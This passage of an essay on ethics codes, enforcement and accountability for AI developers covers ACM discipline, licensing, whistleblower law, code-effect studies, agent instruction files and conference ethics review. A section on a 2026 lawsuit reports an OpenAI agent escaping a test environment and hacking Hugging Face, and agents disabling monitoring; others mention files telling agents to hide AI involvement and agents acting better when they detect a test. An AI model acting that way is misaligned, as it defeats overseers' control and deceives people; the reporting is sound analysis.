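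This gap has narrowed, as many developers now publish model cards, which describe what a model is for and how it performed in tests. But documenting a choice doesn't show that it was right, and detailed guidance is still arriving slowly. In 2024 ACM's ethics committee was still preparing a series of twelve articles to support the code ACM adopted in 2018.

Accountability has changed the most, but only on the legal side. Patients can sue for malpractice and medical boards can end careers, whereas in 2019 AI developers faced little of this outside areas such as data protection. Since then the EU has adopted its AI Act, and California has taken OpenAI to court over what its agents did. Both apply to companies, but no board can strike off an individual developer, because there is no general register of AI developers. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence*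 (2022) raises the same problem of "on whom" anyone could impose the standards.

Medicine may be too demanding a comparison. Most American engineers hold no licence either, yet Davis counts them as a profession because they share standards. AI developers could also become a profession without a register, but they would first need to agree on standards. Mittelstadt's points about history and methods help to explain why they haven't.

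### How ACM enforces its code

The idea that a profession should police itself is older than computing. In *Using the New ACM Code of Ethics in Decision Making*, Anderson, Johnson and colleagues describe the traditional model, in which a profession writes a code and sets up a board to judge its members, partly to convince the public that it deserves to regulate itself. ACM leaned toward this model until judicial problems led it to adopt an educational code in 1992, worded as statements of personal responsibility.

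ACM kept the power to punish. Under the procedure in force in August 2022, a complainant normally had to come forward within 180 days of the alleged violation. The chair of the ethics committee decided whether to pursue the complaint, and could decline it if another organisation had a greater interest in the case or if it was already the subject of a lawsuit or government investigation. After an inquiry, the chair could recommend a penalty. A member who disagreed could have a hearing, where the Council considered whether the violation was more likely than not to have happened. ACM has since changed the procedure and now sends appeals to a committee instead of its president. Wolf's report lists an update of the enforcement policy with an end date of March 2024.

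Few people use the procedure. Communications of the ACM, the society's magazine, reported in 2023 that ACM had received 5 to 10 complaints a year under the code since 2018, of which 2 to 5 were worth investigating. ACM has roughly 100,000 members, so that is at most one investigation a year for every 20,000 members. There may be few complaints because members behave well, but it seems more likely that people worried about a product at work don't think of complaining to ACM.

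Complaints about publishing are much more common. ACM's *Ethics and Plagiarism Update* counts 376 from 2017 to 2025, including 82 in 2025, 62 of them about authorship or plagiarism. ACM had resolved 183 of the 376 and found a violation in 115. Its penalties can be severe. ACM barred one organiser from its venues for 25 years after the organisers of several conferences added citations of their own work to more than 100 papers by other people. It banned a professor for one year because students had submitted a paper with AI-generated citations that nobody had checked.

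The best-documented expulsion also concerns publishing. In June 2021 the ACM Council voted unanimously to expel Tao Li, a professor of computer engineering at the University of Florida. *Upholding ACM's principles* describes how he gave a graduate student the names of the reviewers of the student's paper and had the student draft reviews for them to post. He also coerced the student into publishing after the student warned that the results might be false. ACM barred Li from its publications until 2036.

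That is a heavy penalty for a professor, whose career depends on publishing. But Li's offences involved peer review, which ACM and its sister society, the IEEE, run themselves. None of the cases ACM describes in these accounts involves a harmful product.

ACM also says little about the people it punishes. It keeps a database of penalties, which conference chairs search before they appoint volunteers. SIGCHI, ACM's group for research on how people use computers, explains that a chair who proposes a banned person is not told the offence or the length of the ban. Employers have no access to the database. A 2023 draft policy would have let ACM tell an offender's employer in serious cases, but a law firm advised that "the risk of a defamation claim is significant".

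ACM's code binds only members. Anyone can complain to the Australian Computer Society, but only about a member, and its *Professional Ethics, Conduct and Complaints* provides for sanctions by a disciplinary committee. ACM's ethics committee has been exploring since June 2023 whether the code could apply to non-members, with a $5,000 budget. ACM's rules on harassment and publishing already apply to non-members who want to attend its events or appear in its journals. ACM can enforce rules on anyone who wants something it controls, as conferences do with authors, but it has little power over a company that trains models in private.

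### Review as a condition of funding

Biomedicine uses the same kind of power on a much larger scale. American scientists come under the rules on human subjects without joining a society, because their universities need federal money, which is conditional on ethics review. In Stanford HAI's interview *Rob Reich* (2022), Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford, points out that even someone who invents a drug in a garage can't simply test it on the neighbours, because the Food and Drug Administration has to approve the trial. By contrast, he says, AI developers can train a model as they please, deploy it and share it.

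At Stanford, Reich's university, researchers who want a grant from the AI institute must first go through an Ethics and Society Review. They write down the risks their project poses to society and how they will reduce them, then answer questions from a panel drawn from fields such as medicine, history and philosophy. The Stanford team reported in 2021 that 58% of the researchers who answered its survey thought the review had influenced their project's design. This is the researchers' own judgement, from a small group at one university, but the review at least reached them before they had done the work.

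Grant conditions have less force where most powerful AI systems are built, since companies pay for their own research and have no grant to lose. Governments could attach similar conditions to the AI they buy. In 2026 the Pentagon used its buying power to oppose limits on military use, dropping Anthropic for insisting on them. Ethics review works in biomedicine partly because Congress, hospitals and universities all support it. Boddington (2017) concludes more generally in *Codes of Professional Ethics* that a code can function well only with the backing of both institutions and society.

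### What happens to practitioners who object

When a code has no such backing, people who want to follow it have to rely on their own position at work. In 2023 David Widder and colleagues reported on the ethical concerns of software engineers across five continents, based on 115 survey responses and 21 interviews. The concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether the engineer's whole industry should exist, and included surveillance, advertising and military work. Even engineers in relatively strong positions often lacked the power to resolve them. Some felt too insecure to press their concerns, and company incentives worked against doing so. Widder and colleagues concluded that practitioners need collective power to solve ethical problems, as well as help identifying them. An educational code, the kind ACM chose in 1992, mainly helps people identify problems.

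People whose job is AI ethics fare little better. Also in 2023, Sanna Ali and colleagues studied technology workers whose task was to bring ethics into product development. Product launches took priority over their work, which was hard to express in the metrics that companies reward. Frequent reorganisations cut them off from colleagues they depended on. Those who raised problems took a personal risk, especially if they came from marginalised backgrounds. Some Google DeepMind staff gave similar accounts in 2026 and decided they needed a union.

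People with a grievance may be more willing to talk to researchers, so these studies can't show how often managers listen and fix the problem. They do show that people often know what is right but face other obstacles to doing it. ACM considers retaliation against someone who reports a violation in good faith inconsistent with its code, but it can act only against members and can't give anyone their job back.

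### Shared norms

Reich thinks AI researchers could build stronger norms themselves, as biologists did with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Jennifer Doudna, one of its inventors, helped bring together researchers and their professional societies, who agreed not to edit human eggs, sperm or embryos. When a scientist later edited embryos anyway, conferences disinvited him, journals refused his papers, and the Chinese government eventually imprisoned him. Reich says almost no one can name an AI scientist who lost their standing because of a model. He suspects that a researcher could build a tool to predict crime from people's faces without harming their career.

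In June 2020 more than a thousand researchers and others signed an open letter against a paper that claimed to predict criminality from photographs of faces, and the publisher, Springer Nature, said it would not publish it. The protest worked because the team behind the paper wanted to publish it. A company selling the same tool to police forces would have had less to lose.

The CRISPR norm also had the advantage of a clear line that biologists agreed on, and anyone who announced an edited baby had plainly crossed it. AI researchers have no equivalent agreement, and one would be hard to reach because their disputes are often about degree, such as how much testing a model needs before release. Besides norms, Reich wants auditing agencies, statements of a system's likely effects before release, and something like an IRB for AI projects. He gives little weight to company codes unless they become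 standard across the industry, since a bad practice that one company gives up can continue at the next.

### Licences and malpractice

Mittelstadt calls it a "regulatory oddity" that governments license professionals but not the people who build systems to replace them. He suggests first licensing developers of high-risk or public-sector systems, such as facial recognition for the police. Strümke and colleagues want AI developers to have a professional code modelled on medicine's. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, makes the most developed case for licensing in her article *AI's Hippocratic Oath*. She would require engineers to hold a licence to build commercial AI products. They would also write technical standards for each domain, police one another and be liable for malpractice.

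Licensing is attractive because it takes effect before anyone is harmed. An engineer who skipped a safety test would risk losing her licence, and so would any replacement who did the same.

Malpractice is harder to transfer. A court decides whether a doctor was negligent by comparing her with what competent doctors do, and software has no well-defined standard of care. Sharma expects licensed engineers to create one. Even with a standard, it would be hard to decide who had breached it. Mittelstadt notes that problems in AI systems can rarely be traced to one person or action, whereas a patient usually knows who operated on her. If a model discriminates, the cause may lie in data that one team collected, a training target that another team set, and a customer's decision to use the model for hiring. A court could hold the company responsible for all of it, but that is ordinary corporate liability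 and doesn't require a profession.

ACM opposed licensing software engineers around 2000 as premature. American examiners introduced a licensing exam for them in 2013 but withdrew it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it over five sittings. This suggests that software engineers won't get licensed voluntarily, but it is weak evidence about a compulsory licence, because most employers didn't require this one. A compulsory licence would raise the same worry as the engineers' ban on competitive bidding, because a profession that controls entry can use that power to keep out competitors.

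### Protection for whistleblowers

Whistleblower laws can protect workers whether or not they belong to a licensed profession. A California law that took effect in January 2026 bars developers of the most advanced AI models from retaliating against certain safety staff who report a catastrophic risk, for example to the state's attorney general. Large developers must also give these staff an anonymous way to report inside the company. The law covers only employees responsible for assessing or managing the most serious safety incidents, and its threshold for a catastrophe is high, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

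Older California law protects employees more generally when they report illegal conduct. A developer who reported a discriminatory hiring tool would therefore probably be protected, since discrimination is illegal, but an engineer who objected to a lawful military contract would not. In the EU, protection for people who report breaches of the AI Act was due to start in August 2026. In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley proposed a federal whistleblower law for AI workers in May 2025.

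These laws protect people who disclose, but not people who refuse. Lund had nothing to disclose on the night before the Challenger launch, because his customer already knew that the engineers objected. He needed a reason to say no that his boss would accept. Whistleblower laws also depend on other rules to define wrongdoing, and much of what worries engineers is legal. A code could fill that gap if legislators protected employees who refuse work that breaks their profession's published standards. Those standards would have to be much more precise than "Avoid harm", or employers and staff would disagree about which refusals were protected.

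### Two substitutes for discipline

Codes can also draw authority from outside pressure, as the University of Oxford project on codes for AI notes. In November 2026, critics of two AI companies used different kinds of pressure.

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI that, by the company's own account, could escape human control. They say Anthropic has "quietly weakened its safety pledges", has lobbied for rules that serve its own interests, and "is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They included Nobel laureates and, according to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), Guillaume Verdon, who is known online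 as Beff Jezos and campaigns for faster AI development.

The statement resembles a professional censure, in which respected people declare publicly that someone has fallen below an acceptable standard. But the signatories applied no written rule and held no hearing. Anthropic had already defended the change to its pledges, and nobody had to weigh that defence before the statement came out. Some signatories have interests of their own, such as Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI, a rival of Anthropic, but many others are mathematicians and philosophers with no obvious stake. The statement didn't stop the sale, which raised more than $81 billion.

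Two days earlier, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agent escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment, then used stolen credentials and an unknown software flaw to get into Hugging Face's servers. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety and knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards. He calls the company a "public nuisance", a legal term for something that endangers the public, and wants a judge to make it change its practices and give up any profits from them. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that he considers the attack "entirely foreseeable". He also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations, according to *California sues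 OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major lab has identified, and that it has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

The suit has much of what the statement lacks, including a judge, a chance for OpenAI to respond and penalties that could be serious. But Bonta relies partly on OpenAI's own disclosures, such as its report that agents inside the company had disabled monitoring, and some companies may publish less if they learn that their safety reports can become evidence against them. A professional body might avoid this problem by offering confidentiality in return for candour, although ACM's experience suggests that confidentiality also keeps the public from learning much.

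No computing society appears to have publicly invoked its code in either affair. *The MisAnthropic Statement* cites no professional code. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, signed it as an individual, and no computing society was among the signatories named at its launch. Bonta's case, as Boone describes it, rests on state law and OpenAI's own promises.

The ACM code has a relevant rule on deploying systems whose future risks are hard to predict, but OpenAI was testing the agent at the time, so whether the rule applied is debatable. ACM could have raised the question only with individual employees who were members, not with OpenAI itself. If the 2022 time limit still applies, anyone who wants to file a complaint against one of them has until about mid-January 2027. The chair could decline the case because California is already suing.

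## Whether reading a code changes what people decide

ACM investigates only a handful of complaints a year, but its code could still do good if people who read it made better decisions. ACM expects this, since it offers the code as "a basis for ethical decision making". In 2018 three researchers at North Carolina State University tested whether reading the code has this effect on people who write software. Other researchers had already spent decades running similar tests on company codes.

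### An experiment with the ACM code

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) reports an experiment using vignettes, short written scenarios in which people say what they would do. To find realistic scenarios, the team first interviewed six software engineering researchers, and concluded that people might not remember the ethical decisions they had made at work or might not want to discuss them face to face. The team turned instead to a website where programmers ask one another for advice, and sorted 82 posts about ethics into six topics, such as collecting users' data and being honest with customers. They wrote 15 vignettes from these posts and adapted six more from an older study of company codes. After nine graduate students had tried all 21, the team kept 11, favouring those on which people disagreed because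 a code can't improve an answer that everyone already gives.

The participants were 63 undergraduates on a software engineering course, who earned extra credit, and 105 American developers with at least five years' experience, recruited by a survey company. All imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers divided them at random into two groups. One group (29 students and 49 professionals) read that the company built its culture on the ACM code, saw a short version of the code and had a link to the full text. The comparison group (34 students and 56 professionals) read only that the company built its culture on strong ethical standards. Everyone went through the 11 vignettes in random order, choosing one of two actions or "unsure" for each.

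The two groups' answers did not differ significantly on any vignette, among either students or professionals. This was also true when the researchers counted only the students who had opened the full code or spent at least 30 seconds on the company description.

One vignette was based on the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which engineers programmed some diesel cars to cut their pollution only when the software detected an official test. Participants said whether they would write software that evades a test in this way.

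| Group | Would write it | Unsure | Chose the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students with the ACM code (29) | 5 | 1 | 23 |
| Students without it (34) | 7 | 3 | 24 |
| Professionals with the ACM code (49) | 21 | 1 | 27 |
| Professionals without it (56) | 21 | 3 | 32 |

Two in five professionals were willing to write the cheating software. The share was 43% among those who had the ethics code and 38% among those who did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

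After the vignettes, participants could say whether any vignette reminded them of a news story. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal would write the software, compared with 12 of the other 44, a difference that would rarely arise by chance (p = .013). McNamara and colleagues suggest that stories about real consequences may influence developers more than a code does.

The evidence for this promising idea is weak. The researchers didn't choose at random who knew about the scandal. Students who follow the news may be more cautious anyway, and a student who recognised the story also knew which answer had led to scandal. The question also failed to identify everyone who knew about it. Only one of the 105 professionals mentioned the scandal, which had by then cost Volkswagen $30 billion, and some of the others must have heard of it.

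### What the result can rule out

The university announced the experiment under the headline *Code of Ethics Doesn't Influence Decisions of Software Developers* (NC State, 2018), and critics of AI principles such as Munn have since cited the study. But an experiment that finds no significant difference could have missed a real one if too few people took part.

Statisticians describe an experiment's sensitivity by its power, the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size. A common target is 80%. The smallest gap between two groups that an experiment can detect with 80% power is roughly

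2.8 × √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p is the share of people who choose an option, and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups. The 2.8 combines the usual 5% significance threshold with the 80% target. With p at 40%, as in the Volkswagen vignette, and groups of 49 and 56, the result is 2.8 × √(0.24 × 0.038), or about 0.27. The code would have had to change the share of professionals choosing an option by about 27 percentage points, for example from 40% to 13%, for the experiment to detect the change reliably.

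Even that figure is optimistic. Because the researchers tested 11 vignettes, they required stronger evidence for each one to reduce the risk of false positives. If the code affected only one vignette, the smallest gap the study could detect rises to about 35 points.

For the Volkswagen counts, the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, runs from a 13-point fall in the share of professionals willing to cheat to a 24-point rise. The code therefore probably didn't halve that share, which would have been a fall of about 19 points. It could still have reduced it by 10 points, which would be worthwhile because a code costs almost nothing to hand out. An experiment of this size would detect a fall from 40% to 30% only about one time in five. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 350 people in each group, nearly seven times as many.

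Some of the other differences may reflect effects of this size. On the vignette about collecting users' data, people who had the code chose one of the two answers more often, by 16 percentage points among students and 13 among professionals. On the vignette about the responsibility to report a problem, the gap was about 12 points in both groups. Chance alone would produce a few gaps like these across 11 vignettes, and on another vignette the difference went in opposite directions for students and professionals. The experiment can't distinguish chance from a modest effect, but it is strong evidence against a large effect on most decisions, because a 27-point shift on all 11 vignettes would almost certainly have shown up on at least one.

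The result is also limited because participants reported only their intentions, and nobody lost a job or a bonus by giving the ethical answer. The comparison group also read that ethics mattered to the company, so the experiment compared a code with a reminder rather than with no message about ethics. If both the code and the reminder made people more careful, the groups would look alike.

Lichtenberg expects a code to make people see their own conduct for what it is, and the vignettes also partly did this. Developers in the experiment didn't have to notice that a routine request raised an ethical problem, because the researchers had already identified the problem and described it. The pilot interviews left doubt about whether people remember their ethical decisions at work, which suggests that noticing may be the harder part. The experiment didn't test whether developers would notice such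 problems themselves.

The study also didn't test repeated exposure. Participants saw the code once, possibly for less than a minute, so the result doesn't show whether training, pressure from colleagues or the threat of punishment affects decisions. It may still be a fair test of how developers usually meet the ACM code, if they meet it at all. Only 39 of the 105 professionals knew before the study that ACM had one.

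### Research on company codes

Many more studies have examined the codes that companies write for their own staff. Unlike ACM, a company can dismiss someone who ignores its code. If company codes still have trouble changing behaviour, a professional society should expect at least as much trouble with its own.

The North Carolina experiment was modelled on one in *Can corporate codes of ethics influence behavior?* (Cleek and Leonard, 1998). Cleek and Leonard gave 150 business students seven scenarios and concluded that company codes didn't influence their decisions. The two experiments agree, but both had small samples, and they are less independent than two separate findings would normally be because they share a method and some scenarios.

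Kaptein and Schwartz (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Business Codes*, collected 79 studies and found no consensus on whether codes work. Codes were effective in 35% of the studies, the link was weak in 16%, there was no significant link in 33%, and the results were mixed in 14%. One study found that codes could do harm.

Much of this disagreement comes from the methods. Most of the studies (61%) asked people for their impressions, and questionnaires tend to give more favourable answers than other methods. In one survey, 91% of managers were satisfied with their own company's code. Experiments with students tend to be more negative, and Kaptein and Schwartz think this is partly because many of them measure decisions immediately after people read a code. They consider such experiments too simple because they believe a code works slowly, through the habits of an organisation. Kaptein also advised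 companies on writing codes, so he had a stake in the question, but the criticism is reasonable and applies to the North Carolina experiment too.

Only four of the 79 studies used more or less objective records. One found that damage to company vehicles at Schiphol Airport in the Netherlands fell by 25% in the six months after the airport introduced a code. The study covered only one organisation, though, and anything else that changed there in those months could have contributed. Another compared 485 American manufacturers and found only a slight link, too small to be significant, between having a code and staying out of trouble with regulators. Comparisons like this can mislead because a company that fears legal action has an extra reason to write a code, so codes can appear alongside misconduct they didn't cause.

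In an older experiment, Hegarty and Sims gave 165 business students a simulated marketing job in which they decided whether to pay kickbacks. Students who had received a letter from the company president supporting ethical behaviour made more ethical decisions than students whose letter didn't mention ethics. A short message from someone in charge can therefore affect decisions, at least in a simulation. The developers in the North Carolina comparison group also received a short message about the company's ethics, which may be one reason the code had no measurable additional effect.

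Ford and colleagues used a situation much like Robert Lund's. A boss has made a calculation error that makes a break-even project look very profitable, and asks an employee to sign the false report and destroy the correct figures. Some participants read that the company's code promised amnesty to anyone who told the boss's superior the truth, and the others read that the code didn't cover the situation. The two groups' decisions differed by only 3%. Ford and colleagues concluded that codes aren't really effective, but Kaptein and Schwartz reply that the experiment shows only that the boss had more influence than the code. That distinction hardly matters for Davis's argument, since he wanted a code that would let an engineer resist that influence. The experiment also tested a promise of amnesty from the employer, which is different from knowing that colleagues would refuse too.

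### Having a code and enforcing it

A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies, so it can detect effects that a small experiment would miss. *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño, 2010) is a meta-analysis of research on unethical decisions at work that treated having a code and enforcing it as separate factors. According to *Effective, but not all the time* (Kotzian, Stöber and colleagues, 2021), it found that ethical intentions and behaviour were worse where a code existed but better where the organisation enforced its code. Organisations with problems may be more likely to adopt a code, so the first result needn't mean that codes make people less ethical, but it does make it hard to argue that publishing a code is enough.

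In the meta-analysis, several factors predicted unethical behaviour better than they predicted intentions, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Vignette experiments that measure only intentions may therefore understate how strongly some factors influence people at work.

Other reviews are more favourable to codes. Schell-Busey (2009), in a doctoral dissertation on corporate crime, pooled the evidence and found that codes and supporting measures, such as enforcement, help. Helin, Babri and Davidson, in *An Updated Inquiry into the Study of Corporate Codes of Ethics*, reviewed research from 2005 to 2016 and concluded that codes can have both positive and negative outcomes. According to Kotzian and colleagues, most of the reviewed studies that looked at outcomes found a positive link. The reviewers agree much more about enforcement than about the effect of a code on its own.

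In *Good apples in good barrels*, Slaughter and colleagues (2020) brought people into a laboratory, presented a code of conduct and gave them a chance to earn extra money by acting unethically. The study therefore measured behaviour and not just intentions. People behaved better after they had seen the code strictly enforced, but only if they were already conscientious. When people knew about a code but not about its enforcement, they treated it much like one they had seen weakly enforced.

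The finding supports only half of Ladd's claim that codes are unnecessary for good people and useless for bad ones. Even strict enforcement did not improve the less conscientious people, but the conscientious people, who on Ladd's account didn't need a code, were the ones who responded. ACM says little about the people it punishes, so most developers don't know how strictly it enforces its code. If they react as the participants did, they will assume that ACM doesn't enforce it.

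*The Influence of Formal and Informal Ethical Systems on Employees' Unethical Decisions* (Koetz and Hudson, 2025) reports an experiment with 374 people that varied colleagues' behavior as well as the code. In the scenario, Alex, a new manager at a technology company, is choosing a supplier when one of the candidates sends a gift. The code either clearly tells staff to return gifts or makes only general statements. The punishment for breaking it is either dismissal and possible prosecution, or a verbal warning and some training. Alex's colleagues either return every gift or accept them all. To get more candid answers, the researchers asked participants what Alex would do as well as what they would do themselves.

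Colleagues' behaviour mattered most. Where colleagues accepted gifts, a clear code reduced unethical intentions only when combined with strong punishment. Strong punishment without a clear rule could make matters worse. Koetz and Hudson had expected formal rules to make little difference where colleagues already behaved well.

These results fit Davis's account, in which a code's effect depends on how colleagues act, better than they fit the idea that reading a code is enough to change behavior. An experiment in which each person reads a code alone leaves out the influence of colleagues, which Davis considered essential. The results are also discouraging for Davis, because they suggest that a clear rule on its own won't change a group that already behaves badly, even though such groups need one most.

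The details of a code may also matter. Kotzian and colleagues kept a code's content the same and varied its presentation. Codes signed by the company's executive board worked better than unsigned ones, perhaps because a signature suggests that someone with power intends to act on the text. It made no difference whether the tone was positive or negative. Codes also vary widely in quality, so a study that only records whether a company has one averages good and bad codes together. The Institute of Business Ethics, a British organisation that promotes codes, reported in *Quality matters* that only 54% of the 350 largest companies on the London stock market had a public code, and that just 57% of those codes met its standard for a good one.

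### Research with AI practitioners

People who build AI may respond to a code differently from business students, but much of the recent research on AI practitioners relies on self-reports. Rani, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI*, interviewed seven practitioners, surveyed 51 and checked the results with four industry experts. They concluded that companies don't do enough to turn ethical guidelines into everyday procedures, and that practitioners lack the frameworks and resources to do this. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study with funding from Google, used interviews and a survey to examine how product managers make ethical decisions about generative AI.

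These studies can identify obstacles that a vignette would miss, such as a missing procedure or a deadline. They can't show whether a code would change anyone's decisions, because the researchers didn't give a code to some teams and withhold it from others. Kaptein and Schwartz recommended in 2008 that researchers measure several companies before and after each introduces a code. A study of AI projects could randomly assign teams to receive a code with training, a code alone or neither, then use their records to compare, for example, what data they collected and which tests they skipped. It would need many teams and companies willing to let outsiders see the results.

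### Instructions for AI agents

AI agents now write much of the world's software, so they are often the ones reading rules about it. Developers give these agents standing instructions in text files stored with a project's code. Some files apply to the whole project, and others only to a particular task, such as reviewing a change. An agent that loads such a file reads it at the start of the work, but most professional societies can't expect their members to do the same with an ethics code.

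In *Ethics by Configuration*, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) examined 40,079 of these files from 8,893 public software projects. They used two language models to compare each section of a file with the eight AI principles that the Australian government published in 2019, and checked samples of the results by hand. They found ethics-related statements in 39.4% of the files and 61.5% of the projects. The models made some mistakes, but the researchers' checks suggest that missed files and false alarms roughly cancel out. A bigger limitation is that the study counted any instruction that matched a principle, so some of the statements are ordinary good engineering, such as keeping passwords out of published code.

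The principles appeared very unevenly. Accountability appeared in 20.6% of files, transparency in 16.0%, privacy and security in 15.1%, and reliability and safety in 14.4%, but fairness in only 5.6% and human, social and environmental wellbeing in 0.6%.

The researchers then read 702 samples closely to see what the principles meant in practice. Of the 95 files they read on accountability, 57 required the agent to get human approval before acting, such as before deleting something or publishing a change, but only 15 called for a human to review the finished work. Transparency mostly meant explaining changes and admitting failures to the developers. Of the 15 files that covered crediting AI for its work, six included instructions to remove any sign of AI involvement.

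Fairness meant translating the software into other languages and making it usable for people with disabilities. None of the 93 fairness files that the researchers read closely mentioned discrimination or bias, which are central to most published AI principles. Rules about them are clearly rare, but some probably exist in other files. If 3% of all the fairness files contained one, a random sample of 93 would still miss them all about one time in 17.

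The instructions mostly protect the people who write them. About 57% of the samples mentioned developers, the project's maintainers or its community, while only 20% mentioned the software's eventual users or society. The engineers' code of 1912 similarly put clients and employers first, but here the pattern has a more innocent explanation, since instruction files are meant to organise work on a project. A developer fixing an accounting program may see no question of discrimination in it, though that excuse is weaker for a tool that screens job applicants.

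Gao and colleagues did not test whether agents obey the instructions, and they point out that a written instruction doesn't guarantee compliance. An agent reads it along with everything else in its working memory, which may include conflicting instructions from outside the project. Developers can also use settings and small programs that block an action, such as reading a file of passwords. Only 1.4% of the ethics-related files were of these kinds, so, as with company codes, people have written many more rules than they have arranged to enforce. The researchers may, however, have missed some rules written as program code.

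Testing whether a rule works should be easier with an agent than with a developer. Researchers can run an agent on the same task as often as they can afford, with the code and without it, but they can't ask a professional to face the same decision 1,000 times. They could then detect differences of a few points, whereas the North Carolina experiment needed a difference of 27. Gao and colleagues call for tests of this sort on realistic software projects. Researchers would still have to conceal the purpose of the test, because an agent that recognises an ethics test might behave better than it does on real tasks.

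## Ethics statements and ethics review at research conferences

Conference organisers can make researchers write about ethics by refusing papers that don't discuss it, but it is less clear that the writing changes the research. Researchers who know from the start that they will have to justify their choices may choose differently. If they learn of the requirement a week before the deadline, they can only describe what they have already done.

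### NeurIPS since 2020

In 2020 the organisers of NeurIPS required every paper to include a broader impact statement on the work's ethical aspects and possible consequences for society. In 2021 they made the statement optional and asked authors to concentrate on negative effects. They also added a checklist, ethics guidelines and a separate ethics review that could lead to rejection.

In 2021 Priyanka Nanayakkara and colleagues analysed a sample of the 2020 statements for whether they described good or bad consequences, how specific they were and how certain they sounded. The statements covered topics including bias, privacy, jobs and the environment. Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues compiled the statements from all the 2020 papers and concluded in 2022 that conferences need to give authors the right incentives, clearer expectations and more open discussion of what they write.

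Also in 2022, David Liu and colleagues studied 231 impact statements and all the public ethics reviews from the 2021 conference. They examined whether authors presented themselves as able to prevent harm and whom those authors held responsible for preventing it. The ethics reviewers' recommendations included adding or removing passages, which changes the paper but not the research.

All three groups studied texts that authors wrote for submission, so they couldn't tell whether the requirement had led anyone to pick a different dataset or drop a project. Few authors could have planned their 2020 papers around the requirement, which was new that year. A better test would follow projects from the start and compare those aimed at a conference that requires a statement with similar ones aimed at a conference that doesn't.

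Under the current NeurIPS *Main Track Handbook* (2026), authors must fill in a checklist on reproducibility, transparency, research ethics and societal impact. They don't need a section on broader impacts, but they should still consider the harm their work might do, and can discuss it anywhere in the paper. NeurIPS tells reviewers that answering "no" to a checklist question is typically not a reason to reject a paper, and that authors who admit to possible harms should generally be rewarded for it. This makes it safer for authors to be honest, but it also means that those who fill in the checklist without thinking will usually do as well as those who consider the questions carefully.

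The checklist draws on the NeurIPS Code of Ethics, under which authors who study people are expected to go through their institution's ethics process. Where none exists, NeurIPS accepts an informal equivalent, such as a review by the authors' peers. Authors in countries without review boards can therefore follow the rule, although they may get to choose the peers who review their work.

### What happens when a reviewer raises a concern

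Ethics review at NeurIPS starts when an ordinary reviewer, or the area chair who oversees a group of papers, flags a paper for a suspected violation of the Code of Ethics. The organisers then send it to volunteer ethics reviewers, who each take up to five papers. In 2026 the ethics reviewers did most of this work between 6 and 20 July, and dealt with late requests until 13 August.

The ethics reviewers comment on the risks and suggest ways to reduce them. The authors can reply, and the ordinary reviewers and the area chair consider the comments. The programme committee alone decides which papers to accept, so the ethics reviewers can't reject a paper. In extreme cases the programme chairs may reject a paper on ethical grounds, however good the science is.

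NeurIPS rarely rejects papers on ethical grounds, and its call for ethics reviewers describes the process as neither disciplinary nor punitive. When past committees rejected papers for gross violations, they gave the authors detailed guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit. The organisers don't publicly label flagged papers, and if a paper is accepted, its authors decide whether to publish the ethics review. This protects authors from a stigma they may not deserve, but it also keeps other researchers from learning what the committee considers unacceptable.

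Advice in July can still improve a paper. Authors can add a licence that limits how others use a dataset, restrict access to a risky model, or tell a company about a flaw in its product. They can't obtain consent from people whose data they have already collected and used. Even harms from publication may be hard to stop by then, because NeurIPS lets authors post papers online before review.

The process also depends on somebody noticing the problem. Suppose a conference receives 10,000 papers, 100 of which have a serious ethical problem, and each paper has four reviewers who each have a 20% chance of spotting it. If they notice problems independently, the probability that at least one of them flags the paper is

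1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.59

About 41 of the 100 papers would go unflagged. The real number would probably be higher, because reviewers with similar training tend to overlook the same things. One security researcher interviewed by Hantke and colleagues suggested also checking a random sample of papers. Checking 500 of the unflagged papers would turn up only about two of the 41, but it would give the chairs a first idea of how many they are missing.

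### Mandatory ethics sections at USENIX Security

The four leading security research conferences are USENIX Security, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, ACM's Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS), and the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS). The USENIX organisers first mentioned research ethics in one sentence of their 2013 call for papers, and the other three conferences had followed by 2017. Ethics committees began to appear in 2022, partly in response to a study in which researchers tried to slip vulnerabilities into the Linux kernel.

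USENIX Security 2025 was the first of the four to require an ethics section in every paper. Its final rules required a section titled "Ethics considerations" immediately before the references and gave authors an extra page they could use for it. At submission, authors had to attest that they had read the guidance, that they believed they had done the research ethically, and that their plans after publication were ethical. In separate guidelines, the organisers required authors to consider ethics thoroughly but did not require them to follow the guidelines precisely.

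Hantke and colleagues report that the organisers rejected over 20% of the papers in the first of the year's two submission cycles, mainly for lacking the newly required ethics section. Doupé (2025), in *An Analysis of the Peer Review Process in Security*, quotes the programme chairs' figures for the whole year. The chairs rejected 350 of 2,385 submissions for breaking submission policies of any kind, 245 in the first cycle and 105 in the second.

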